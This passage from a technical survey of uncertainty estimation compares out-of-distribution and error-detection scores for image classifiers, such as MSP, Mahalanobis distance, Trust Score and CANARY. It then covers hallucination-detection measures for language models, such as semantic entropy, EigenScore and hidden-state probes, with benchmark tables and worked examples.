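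Another option is to give the classifier an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) concludes that detectors trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs tend to do better than others, provided the examples cover the relevant cases well.

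### Epistemic uncertainty and larger encoders

Li and colleagues reject Bayesian methods and ensembles as a general solution because epistemic uncertainty about the label shrinks as familiar data accumulate. But their experiment with a three-class head varied only the last layer's weights, so it provides little evidence about full ensembles, whose members have separate encoders.

Scale helps more consistently. Among the label-space results, MaxLogit had an FPR95 of 80% on ImageNet-OOD with a ResNet-50 and 45% with DINOv2 ViT-G, a very large encoder trained on 142 million unlabelled images. Even with this encoder, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and the best published score performed much worse than the oracle. Selecting the useful directions again removed much of this difference.

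Some of the apparent benefit of scale comes from having seen the test classes. In a comparison of 54 models, Li and colleagues noticed a sharp rise in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD for those pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the source of that collection. More recent results from Rozumnyi and colleagues show a similar pattern. The figures are FPR95 for the best of 21 detectors on each collection:

| Encoder | Trained on ImageNet-21k labels | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
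|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 59.4% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | No | 29.3% | 40.7% | 68.7% |
| DINOv3-7B | No | 18.1% | 38.4% | 64.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | Yes | 17.0% | 25.7% | 67.8% |
| EVA02-L | Yes | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% |

EVA02-L is only about 1 point better than DINOv3-7B on NINCO but nearly 20 points better on ImageNet-OOD. EVA02-L's pretraining included labels for the ImageNet-OOD classes that are meant to be unfamiliar. All the figures somewhat overstate performance because they use the best of 21 detectors for each collection, which nobody can choose in advance.

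Progress on NINCO has nonetheless been large, from 59% to 17%. It has been much smaller on Fi-ImageNet-1k, which consists of the 655 mislabelled validation pictures described in the first section. These pictures entered ImageNet because people mistook their contents for a known class, so they are unusually difficult. They also come from the same source as the familiar images, so a detector can't rely on differences between collections.

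### Why a better density model can detect worse

In 2018 and 2019, several groups found that generative models could give unfamiliar images higher likelihood than familiar ones. Likelihood can therefore be an unreliable measure of familiarity, even though these models learn the distribution of the images themselves.

An input can have high density without being typical. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, almost every sample lies about 55 units from the centre. The centre has the highest density, yet samples almost never fall near it. Measuring typicality instead requires choosing a property to check, and the result depends on that choice. For example, the centre's distance from zero is very unusual, but the average of its coordinates is ordinary.

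The level of detail matters too. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learns these frequencies perfectly will give every dog a far lower familiarity score than any cat, which does not help detect other animals.

Their one-dimensional example shows that fitting the familiar data better can make detection worse. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a Gaussian with an adjustable centre μ, and inputs with low density under the model count as unfamiliar. Setting μ = 0 matches the familiar distribution exactly and gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving μ to −2 fits the familiar data badly but raises the AUROC to 0.921. The correct model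 gives inputs at −2 and 2 the same density, whereas the wrong one ranks almost all inputs from left to right, which is the best ranking for this pair of distributions.

The likelihood ratio gives that ranking without distorting the model. Unlike density, it also stays the same when the inputs are expressed in different coordinates. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ratio is the principled method, not merely a repair for failing density scores. But it requires a distribution for unfamiliar inputs, and any practical version has to use a substitute for that distribution.

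Li and colleagues found the same tension in real models. They fitted Gaussians to the ResNet-50 features of each ImageNet class, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix. The fit to familiar images got worse, while detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Balachandran's explanation is that Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to shifts in directions where familiar data vary a lot. In Balachandran's tests, moving towards the identity matrix raised AUROC by up to 0.08 in most settings but lowered it in a few.

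Modern image generators can also fail to recognise unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues scored images by the loss of a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, which measures how well the model removes added noise. The score detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on textures. The model often reconstructed textures accurately even though it hadn't been trained on that collection.

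### Naming the unfamiliar classes

CLIP-style models offer a way to specify what unfamiliar images might contain, because one can add names of classes outside ImageNet to their list. The score is the share of the picture's total similarity that goes to ImageNet names:

s(x) = Σ_c a(x, c) / (Σ_c a(x, c) + Σ_m a(x, m)), where a = e^(similarity/0.01)

Here c runs over the ImageNet names and m over the added ones. Suppose a photograph of a Denison barb has a similarity of 0.28 to "electric ray" and 0.30 to the added name "Denison barb", and all other names contribute negligibly. The share is 1 without the added name and 0.12 with it.

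Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight such models on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Without added names, the best scores had an average FPR95 of 77.8%. Adding 5,000 words from a general dictionary reduced the average to 74.6%. Adding 20 close relatives of every ImageNet class, generated by a language model, reduced it to 58.6%, with 51.3% for the best model. Adding the true names of the unfamiliar objects reduced the average to 13.8%, with a best result of 6.0%.

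The representations therefore contained most of the information needed, even for these difficult pictures. The missing information was which alternatives to look for, much as Mahalanobis distance had no information about which directions to use. No single list of names worked on every dataset. On iNaturalist plants, the general dictionary gave an FPR95 of 1.2%, while the list of close relatives gave 40.4%.

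### Using an imperfect filter

Li and colleagues acknowledge that existing scores sometimes give reasonable results and that broad pretraining generally improves them. They object to treating the scores as estimates of whether an input comes from another distribution. A score that is not such an estimate can still be useful for filtering inputs.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming pictures are unfamiliar and resemble those in NINCO. At the usual threshold, the best EVA02-L detector would flag 83 of them, along with 495 familiar pictures. The share of unfamiliar pictures among those accepted would fall from 1% to about 0.2%. If the unfamiliar pictures instead resembled those in Fi-ImageNet-1k, the detector would flag only 35 of them, and the share would fall to about 0.7%. The number of false alarms would be the same in both cases, so the operator could not use it to tell how many unfamiliar pictures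 had been accepted.

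## Catching a classifier's own mistakes

Even a perfect filter for unfamiliar pictures would pass every familiar picture that the classifier gets wrong. The ViT-B/16 network in Shin and Kim's experiments, for example, misclassifies 15.5% of ImageNet's validation pictures. Error detection targets these mistakes, and the measures rank differently on this task. MSP accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images in the ImageNet tests above, but it is very hard to beat at detecting errors, where some distance scores do worse than guessing.

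### The 2023 comparison

Jaeger and colleagues documented this reversal in a benchmark presented at the ICLR conference in 2023. They compared confidence scores from four research fields, which had largely used separate tests, on classifiers trained on six image collections. The test images included ordinary ones, corrupted ones, unseen varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. Every prediction for a new class counted as an error. In the new-class tests, the researchers removed the classifier's mistakes on familiar images, so flagging those mistakes did not affect a confidence score's result.

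The figures below are AUROCs for detecting the errors of ViT-B/16 networks:

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 0.903 | 0.830 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.873 | 0.818 |
| CIFAR-100, new varieties of known classes | 0.818 | 0.576 |
| House numbers, ordinary | 0.902 | 0.864 |
| House numbers, with digits absent from training | 0.938 | 0.973 |
| Wildlife photographs, with classes absent from training | 0.861 | 0.713 |

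On house numbers, MSP is better for ordinary images and Mahalanobis distance is better when some digits are new. But distance is not always better when there are new classes, as the results on the wildlife photographs show.

The gap is widest for new varieties. In that test, the network learned to sort CIFAR-100 images into broad groups of classes, with one class left out of each group during training. It put 80% of the images from the left-out classes in the right group. A distance score may flag such an image as unusual even when the prediction is correct, which would explain an AUROC of only 0.576.

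Across all the tests, no specialised method consistently beat softmax confidence, computed either from one pass or from the average of several dropout passes. Jaeger and colleagues also found little support in the benchmark for the usual split between types of uncertainty. Under that split, mutual information between dropout passes should outperform expected entropy on shifted data, where epistemic uncertainty is high, but they did not find this advantage.

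They also found that rounding can make MSP look worse than it is. Suppose the larger of two logits leads by 18 for one image and by 25 for another. The second image should have the higher MSP, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds both values to exactly 1, so their order is lost. For the ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10, the rounding error rate was 82%, and these errors lowered AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. Using 64-bit numbers, or dividing the logits by a temperature first, largely avoids the problem. Comparisons that did neither may have understated MSP's performance.

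### Trust Score

A plain distance score measures how unusual an input is, but not whether the predicted class fits it. Comparing the prediction with the labels of nearby training examples tests that fit. If a classifier labels a picture as a cat but the most similar training pictures are dogs, the prediction is doubtful even though the picture is not unusual.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, turned this idea into a ratio of two distances:

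1. For each class, discard a share α of the training examples, those in the sparsest regions, because they may be outliers.
2. Measure the distance from the new input to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class.
3. Measure the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
4. Divide the second distance by the first. A high ratio supports the prediction, and a ratio below 1 means that another class is closer.

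Jiang and colleagues note that distances to class centres can replace distances to examples, which makes the score easy to compute in the two-class plane. The score is 6/2 = 3 at (4,0) and 2/2 = 1 at the ambiguous point (0,0). At (2,8) it is 8.9/8 = 1.1, because an input far from both classes is at nearly the same distance from each. Trust Score is therefore almost as low at (2,8) as at (0,0), whereas MSP at (2,8) is 0.9997.

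The method works with any trained classifier, but every stored example needs a class label. Jiang and colleagues also used labels to choose α, picking the value that best identified errors in cross-validation.

"To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier" proves that, with enough data, a sufficiently high trust score means that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a sufficiently low one means that it disagrees. The proof assumes that when an input is clearly closer to one class than to another, the closer class is also more probable. The best possible classifier also makes errors, on 2.3% of inputs in the two-dimensional example, and the guarantee does not cover them.

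The guarantee also weakens in high dimensions. The error in locating a class's dense region shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions the data effectively occupy. With CIFAR-10's 5,000 examples per class, this factor is 0.12 for d = 2 but 0.81 for d = 20.

On five small benchmark datasets, Trust Score identified correct and incorrect predictions more precisely than the classifier's own confidence did, for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. Its advantage shrank as a digit classifier became more accurate. On larger image collections it helped little or not at all, even after the researchers compressed the representations to 20 dimensions. They describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative.

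### Neighbours' labels at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look up neighbours' labels throughout the network. They reason that when a network misclassifies an image, some layer must have moved its representation away from the correct class and closer to the wrong one. Their method works as follows:

1. At each layer, find the 75 training examples with the most similar representations and note their labels.
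2. For each candidate class, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label.
3. Compute the same count for several hundred held-out images, using their correct labels.
4. Give each candidate class a p-value, the share of held-out counts that are at least as large as its own count.
5. Predict the class with the largest p-value. That p-value is the credibility of the prediction.

Suppose a network has two layers, the method looks up five neighbours at each, and eight of the ten neighbours belong to class A and two to class B. The number of neighbours outside the class is 2 for A and 8 for B. If the held-out counts are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, four of the ten are at least 2 and one is at least 8, so the p-values are 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. The method predicts A with a credibility of 0.4. It uses labels for both the neighbours and the held-out images.

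Replacing the network's prediction with the neighbours' prediction hardly changed accuracy on three image collections. Credibility was much lower than softmax confidence on unfamiliar images. For a digit classifier shown letters, credibility averaged 6% and softmax confidence 33%. For a house-number classifier shown CIFAR-10 pictures, credibility averaged 15% and softmax confidence 52%.

A ranking measure such as AUROC, rather than these averages, is needed to tell whether credibility ranks inputs better than softmax confidence. On ordinary house numbers, softmax confidence was almost always above 0.8, while credibility was spread over its whole range, so some familiar images also had low credibility.

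The neighbours did help with mistakes caused by adversarial attacks. After one type of attack, the house-number network classified 4.7% of the altered images correctly, while the neighbours' prediction was right for 80.5%. In the early layers, the altered images still lay near examples of their original class. Papernot and McDaniel also found mislabelled test images through highly credible predictions that contradicted the official label.

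### Combining distance and labels for text

A prediction can be doubtful because no training example is close or because the close ones have other labels. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, combine both signals in a method called kNN-UE. It multiplies every logit by the same number:

W = (α/K) Σ_k e^(−d_k/τ) + λ(S/K + b)

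Here d_k is the distance to the k-th of K neighbours, and S is the number of neighbours whose label matches the prediction. The first term grows as the neighbours get closer, and the second grows as more of their labels match the prediction. A small W pushes the class probabilities towards uniform, much like a high temperature.

Confidence depends on how many neighbours' labels support the prediction. With α = 0.5, τ = 1, λ = 0.5, b = 0.1 and three neighbours, each at a distance of 0.5, W is 0.85 if all three support the prediction and 0.52 if only one does. For logits of 3 and 0, confidence is 0.93 in the first case and 0.83 in the second. The method needs the labels of the stored training examples and a labelled validation set to fit the four constants.

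When a model trained on film reviews was applied to restaurant reviews, adding the label term lowered average confidence from 0.82 to 0.72 on wrong predictions, but only from 0.95 to 0.93 on correct ones. The label term also reduced excess AURC, the part of AURC due to imperfect ranking, by 15% on film reviews and by 21% on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Neighbours' labels don't always help. In a test on finding names of people, places and organisations in news broadcasts, adding the label term raised excess AURC by 14%. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the large number of classes or their very unequal frequencies may be responsible. Distance alone still ranked errors better than ordinary softmax confidence on this task.

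### What MSP leaves out

These methods compute their scores from the same representation as MSP, so the scores are useful only to the extent that they add information MSP doesn't already include.

To first order, as the first section explained, MSP ignores 767 of the 768 directions in a ViT-B/16 representation. The one it responds to is the direction of its gradient, g. If c is the predicted class, a small change δ in the representation changes MSP by approximately g·δ, where:

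g = p_c (w_c − Σ_k p_k w_k)

Here w_k is the head's weight vector for class k.

Softmax confidence loses this information by reducing the logits to a single number. The full set of 1,000 ImageNet logits can in principle preserve the entire representation, which has only 768 features.

A distance score over all 768 directions doesn't necessarily add much. In the two-class plane, the squared distance to the centre of A is (x₁ − 2)² + x₂². The predicted class and its MSP determine x₁, so only x₂² is new. For inputs drawn from the two classes, x₂² doesn't help detect errors, because the chance of a mistake depends only on x₁. It could help only if the inputs changed so that mistakes became more common at unusual values of x₂.

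Shin and Kim found a similar overlap in real networks. They varied three features of a distance score: the part of the representation it used, the distance formula, and whether it compared an image with the whole training set or only with its predicted class. When they used the score alone on ViT-B/16, comparing with the predicted class had the largest effect, improving AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the score with MSP, this advantage fell to about 0.2 points on every network tested, because MSP already contained most of the information about how the classes are arranged.

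The remaining advantage matters more for unusual images. ImageNet-A consists of real photographs chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong. On these photographs, combining MSP with a comparison to the predicted class improved on MSP alone for every network. A comparison with the whole training set helped less and made results worse for ViT-B/16.

### How CANARY works

Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, tries to keep only what MSP lacks:

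1. Run the training images through the frozen network and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. Find the first 512 principal components of their representations and remove them. In ViT-B/16 this leaves a residual with 256 dimensions.
3. Group the stored residuals by class. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest one in the predicted class.
4. Convert this distance to a percentile, s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance.
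5. Convert MSP to a percentile, s_m, in the same way, so that a high value again indicates a normal image.
6. Compute w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r. A low result signals a likely mistake.

The weight w is the value that gives the highest AUROC on labelled validation images. It is 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, an image network on which MSP detects errors less well.

Suppose two images both have an MSP at the 50th percentile, but one has a residual at the 60th percentile and the other has one at the 2nd. With w = 0.95, the second image's unusual residual lowers its score as much as a drop in its MSP from the 50th to the 42nd percentile would. With w = 0.70, it lowers the score as much as a drop from the 50th to the 12th would.

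Removing the principal components has little effect on CANARY's performance. When Shin and Kim varied the number discarded from none to 90% of all dimensions, its AUROC changed by at most 0.0021, even though they argue that a score can avoid duplicating MSP only by discarding these components. Combining the score with MSP seems to make the shared information harmless even when it isn't removed. Removing the components still saves memory, because the detector stores 256 numbers per training image instead of 768. For ImageNet, the reference set takes about 0.6 gigabytes.

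### Results on shifted images

The main test averages results over 77 sets of altered or unusual images. They comprise 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, ImageNet-A, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The figures are mean AUROCs for detecting errors:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
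| Nearest neighbour | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.504 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Trust Score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance more often than not assigned lower uncertainty to errors than to correct predictions. On ConvNeXt-B, another network trained for ImageNet, it reached 0.807. Trust Score, which compares the predicted class with the other classes, was much more stable and came closest to MSP among the distance scores in the table.

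The dataset also affects how well distance scores detect errors. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.800 with the same ViT-B/16 on ObjectNet, an independently collected set of photographs of everyday objects. With ConvNeXt-B on the same dataset, relative Mahalanobis distance scored 0.831, ahead of CANARY at 0.826 and MSP at 0.818. Distance scores can therefore detect errors well in some settings, but a user would need labelled errors to identify those settings.

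CANARY's improvement over MSP is small and depends on how well MSP already works:

| Network | MSP on ordinary images | MSP on shifted images | CANARY on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.854 | 0.855 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.839 | 0.840 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.853 | 0.858 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.830 | 0.838 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.832 | 0.841 |

The networks with the weakest MSP on ordinary images gain the most from CANARY. The largest gain on a single collection was for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R, where AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841. Averaged over all the shifted images, CANARY reduced excess AURC by 11% on EfficientNet-B4 and by less than 1% on ViT-B/16.

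Shin and Kim tested whether MSP's quality drives the gain by comparing two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in fine-tuning. The version with the weaker MSP gained 0.42 percentage points of AUROC, and the other gained 0.08. The comparison rules out architecture as the cause, but it does not fully isolate the effect of MSP because fine-tuning also changes the representation.

CANARY's main practical advantage is that it rarely performs worse than MSP. Across the five networks, it matched or improved MSP's excess AURC in 382 of 385 tests, and its AUROC never fell more than 0.0002 below MSP's, while Trust Score's fell as much as 0.133 below. On two smaller networks trained on CIFAR-100, however, a score based on distance to the decision boundary did better than CANARY on average.

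### Mistakes that look typical

CANARY can't detect an image whose representation is typical of the wrong class. In the two-class plane, some members of A fall near (−2,0), the centre of B. The classifier assigns them to B with a probability of 0.9997, and their neighbours are almost all from B. Distance, neighbours' labels and MSP all point to B, as would any other score computed from the same two coordinates.

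Shin and Kim acknowledge this blind spot and suggest adding signals from outside the representation, such as checks on the raw image. They argue that many difficult images still leave some trace in the residual, because CANARY improved on MSP even for ImageNet-A. But on ViT-B/16 it raised AUROC only slightly, from 0.684 to 0.687. On ResNet-50, CANARY's AUROC was only 0.556, so these errors remained hard to rank.

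### When adding distance makes detection worse

Combining distance with MSP can also make error detection worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a single random seed, and tested it on ordinary images. The deliberately simple distance score rescaled each feature to the same spread and measured the distance to the centre of the predicted class. A logistic regression, fitted on 1,000 labelled images, then combined distance with MSP and entropy.

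The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors and the number of errors among the most trusted predictions. The classifier made 708 errors on 10,000 test images.

| Score | AUROC | Errors in the top 5,000 | Errors in the top 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 | 283 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 282 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 461 |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 | 286 |

Adding distance to maximum softmax probability (MSP) quadrupled the errors in the most trusted half of predictions but made almost no difference in the most trusted 90%. Gogulapati suggests this happened because the logistic regression uses the raw value of MSP, though the study did not test this. Most predictions had an MSP close to 1, where small differences help rank them. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 was only 0.12 standard deviations, so ordinary variation in distance could outweigh it.

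CANARY avoids this problem by using percentiles, which spread out the crowded values near 1, and by choosing the weight that gives the best ranking. But these steps don't make every distance useful. Shin and Kim applied the same combination rule to the error in reconstructing a representation from its main components, and the result was worse than MSP alone in six of eight cases, by up to 0.027 AUROC.

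The weaker ranking also made it harder to guarantee a low error rate. Gogulapati looked for thresholds that would keep errors below 5% of accepted predictions, and used labelled calibration images to compute an upper bound on the error rate for each of 315 candidates, with 95% confidence that all the bounds held at once. With 1,000 calibration images, the chosen MSP threshold accepted 845, including 15 errors. The observed error rate was 1.8%, but the upper bound was 4.0%.

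That threshold accepted 84.8% of the test images, compared with 80.6% for the combination that included distance. With only 250 calibration images, MSP could still accept 70.8%, but no threshold for the combination met the target, so it accepted none.

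## Hidden states and token probabilities in language models

The classifiers discussed so far choose from a fixed list of classes. A language model does the same at each step when it picks the next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. But its whole answer can be any sequence of tokens, and many sequences can have the same meaning. A model can therefore spread its probability over several wordings of a correct answer, or give high probability to every token of a false statement.

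A language model can also be divided into an encoder and a head. Its layers turn the text so far into a vector for each token, called the hidden state, and a final matrix turns the latest token's hidden state into one logit per vocabulary entry. Softmax converts these logits into next-token probabilities. Label-space measures use those probabilities or the answers sampled from them, while representation-space measures use the hidden states. Researchers usually use both kinds of measures to detect errors, and many studies look specifically for hallucinations, which are statements that the evidence available to the model does not support.

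### From tokens to meanings

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* Three of the quantities they define are the closest counterparts of MSP and softmax entropy. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens:

Sequence probability: P(y | x) = Π_t p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Mean token entropy: (1/T) Σ_t H_t

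Semantic entropy: −Σ_m P(C_m) log P(C_m)

Here y_<t stands for the tokens before position t, H_t is the entropy of the next-token distribution at that position, and each C_m is a group of answers with the same meaning.

Sequence probability shrinks as an answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one of 50 tokens has 0.005. Dividing −log P(y | x) by the number of tokens T removes this effect and gives 0.105 for both.

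Semantic entropy requires several answers to the same prompt:

1. Sample a number of answers. Agnimo and colleagues use ten.
2. Use a second model to judge, for each pair, whether each answer implies the other. Group the answers that do.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

Suppose someone asks a model how long a fortnight is. Every word is one token, and the first word of the answer fully determines the second.

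| Possible answers | Mean token entropy | −log sequence probability | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two weeks" (0.5) or "fourteen days" (0.5) | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0 |
| "Two weeks" (0.5) or "ten days" (0.5) | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "Ten days" (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the first word has an entropy of 0.69 and the second has an entropy of 0, so the average is 0.35. Semantic entropy can distinguish a choice between wordings from a choice between answers, but token entropy and sequence probability can't. None of the three measures detects the confident mistake in the last row.

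Semantic entropy also depends on the model used to group answers by meaning. If that model put "two weeks" and "fourteen days" in separate groups, the first row would also score 0.69.

### Three measures of hidden states

An answer has a hidden state for every token at every layer, so computing a distance score first requires reducing them to one vector. Agnimo and colleagues average the hidden states over the answer's tokens, then compute the Mahalanobis distance described earlier. Since there are no classes, they fit a single Gaussian to training examples from the same task, which requires no correctness labels. Their version of relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to general web text.

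EigenScore, the measure from the paper *INSIDE*, uses the spread of hidden states over sampled answers and needs no reference set:

1. Sample S answers and take the hidden state of each answer's last token.
2. Shift each vector so that its entries average zero.
3. Put the dot products of all pairs of vectors in an S × S matrix, and add 0.001 to each diagonal entry.
4. Average the logarithms of the matrix's eigenvalues. A high average indicates uncertainty.

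For two answers whose shifted vectors have length 1, the score is −3.1 if the vectors are identical and about 0 if they are at right angles. The vectors share the same coordinates because they all come from one network, so they are not affected by the arbitrary rotations that made ensemble variance useless for separately trained encoders.

Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, measure the spread within one answer. If h_i is the hidden state for token i and K_ij = h_i·h_j, their geometric entropy at a given layer is:

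S = −log [Σ_ij K_ij² / (Σ_i K_ii)²]

For three unit vectors, S is 0 if all point the same way, 0.59 if two do and the third is perpendicular to them, and 1.10 (log 3) if all are perpendicular to each other. The final score is S divided by 1 + log T, to reduce the effect of length, and averaged over the layers. Computing it requires only the pass that produces the answer.

The measure is based on the idea that hidden states move in a consistent direction when a model recalls a well-learned fact and drift when it makes up an answer. Drift could also have harmless causes, such as an answer that covers several subjects.

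### Probes need correctness labels

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal signals to predict whether an answer is correct. It needs no label for the answer it scores, but it must be trained on labeled answers. The three measures above don't need labeled answers, although they may use the same hidden states as a probe.

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 19 kinds of features from five language models, using seven sets of questions. When the training and test questions came from the same set, a linear probe on the hidden state averaged over tokens and layers had a mean AUROC of 0.828. For strong features, most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labelled answers.

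For open questions, another language model labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference. Counting the words that the answer and the reference share takes less computation. On 100 answers to science questions, one word-overlap measure agreed with a human judge 55% of the time, compared with 94% for the language model. Probes trained on the language model's labels also had the highest AUROC. A probe built without human labels therefore depends on how well the automatic labelling method recognises correct answers.

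### Where the information is

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of methods for language models, arrange uncertainty scores by the point in the model's computation that they use:

1. The updates that individual parts of the network add to the hidden state.
2. The hidden state.
3. The next-token probabilities.
4. The distribution over meanings.

The updates add up to the hidden state, the head converts the hidden state into token probabilities, and grouping answers by meaning converts those probabilities into a distribution over meanings. Each of these quantities determines the next, so it contains all the information in the ones that follow.

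Every step can lose information. Different updates can add up to the same hidden state. The head's normalisation step discards the hidden state's magnitude, but the token probabilities can preserve almost everything else, because the vocabulary is much larger than the number of features in a hidden state. A score such as token entropy reduces that distribution to one number, as maximum softmax probability (MSP) does in an image classifier. Grouping outputs by meaning discards their wording.

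Whether a loss matters depends on the target. If the target depends only on an answer's meaning, discarding the wording does no harm.

To measure how much each point adds, Liang and colleagues first trained probes to predict correctness from features of the meanings of the main answer and 20 sampled ones. They then added token probabilities, hidden states and component updates, in that order, all taken from one pass over the main answer. The figures are AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. TriviaQA and PopQA are collections of factual questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test.

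| Features available to the probe | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Meanings and token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| The above and hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| The above and component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

The order mostly holds, but the gains are small. On TriviaQA, the total gain was about 0.04 for this model and 0.02 for the other two, the untuned version of the same model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The feature sets are cumulative, so the third row shows what hidden states add to the other features, not how well they do alone. On PopQA, the largest set did slightly worse than the one before it. This can happen because extra features, although they don't remove information, can make the useful part harder to learn from limited data.

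Hidden states helped most with confident errors, where token probabilities are least useful, but much of the information about correctness in hidden states is redundant. The researchers divided each hidden state into a part that strongly affects the logits and a remainder that hardly does. A probe on the remainder alone predicted correctness well, yet adding the remainder to the first part barely improved the predictions. Shin and Kim found a similar overlap between distance scores and MSP in image classifiers.

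### Why more information need not give a better score

A probe is trained on labels to identify which differences between hidden states correlate with mistakes. An unsupervised score uses a fixed formula instead, so it may measure differences that don't correlate with mistakes.

Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state follows a Gaussian centred at 1 for correct answers and at −1 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that uses this coordinate has an AUROC of 0.92. If half the answers are correct, the overall mean is 0 and the distances from it have the same distribution for correct and wrong answers, so Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.5. If 80% are correct, the mean moves to 0.6 and the AUROC of distance rises to 0.75. Adding 999 coordinates that vary as much but are unrelated to correctness lowers it to about 0.51. The hidden state contains information about correctness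 in all these cases, and a well-trained probe could ignore the extra coordinates.

Srey and colleagues fitted a Gaussian at each layer to the hidden states of correct answers, then gave a probe the average distance from the Gaussian at every layer. This feature, SATMD, had a mean AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.828 for a probe given the averaged hidden state. Both probes used correctness labels, so the difference suggests that reducing hidden states to distances removed much of the useful information.

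Liang and colleagues also compared their probes with an established score at each point. No score outperformed its corresponding probe. Semantic entropy came close, but EigenScore fell to chance on MMLU, where a probe with access to hidden states had an AUROC of about 0.8. MMLU answers are single letters, and the sampled answers had nearly identical hidden states, so EigenScore had almost no spread to measure. The hidden states still contained information about correctness, but EigenScore uses only the differences between samples.

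Where to measure uncertainty in a language model depends partly on the compute and labels available. Semantic entropy requires repeated sampling, whereas a probe on hidden states requires only one forward pass but must be trained on labelled answers.

### Combining geometric entropy with token entropy

The unsupervised results published in 2026 disagree about whether hidden states are worth using. Medina and colleagues report gains from combining them with token probabilities in a score called GLU:

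GLU = (1 + S̃) · R̄

S̃ is the normalised geometric entropy. R̄ is a token score that multiplies each token's entropy by a term that is larger when the token's logits are low, then averages over the most uncertain tokens. R̄ has a minus sign, so more negative values mean more uncertainty.

They tested GLU on three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and six datasets, including trivia, mathematics and Arabic questions. They call geometric entropy and token entropy "near-orthogonal", meaning almost unrelated, but give no correlation coefficient. Their main illustration plots one model's answers to TriviaQA. Some wrong answers have low token entropy but high geometric entropy, and combining the two measures is meant to catch these confident errors.

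| Score | Mean AUROC over 18 settings |
|---|---|
| GLU | 0.676 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.655 |
| P(True): the model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.654 |
| RAUQ: attention patterns combined with token probabilities | 0.648 |
| LogTokU: an earlier token score based on logits | 0.574 |
| A LogTokU-style score combined with geometric entropy | 0.574 |

GLU matched or beat both RAUQ and LogTokU in 13 of the 18 settings. When the comparison also included average log-probability and P(True), GLU led or tied for the lead in only nine.

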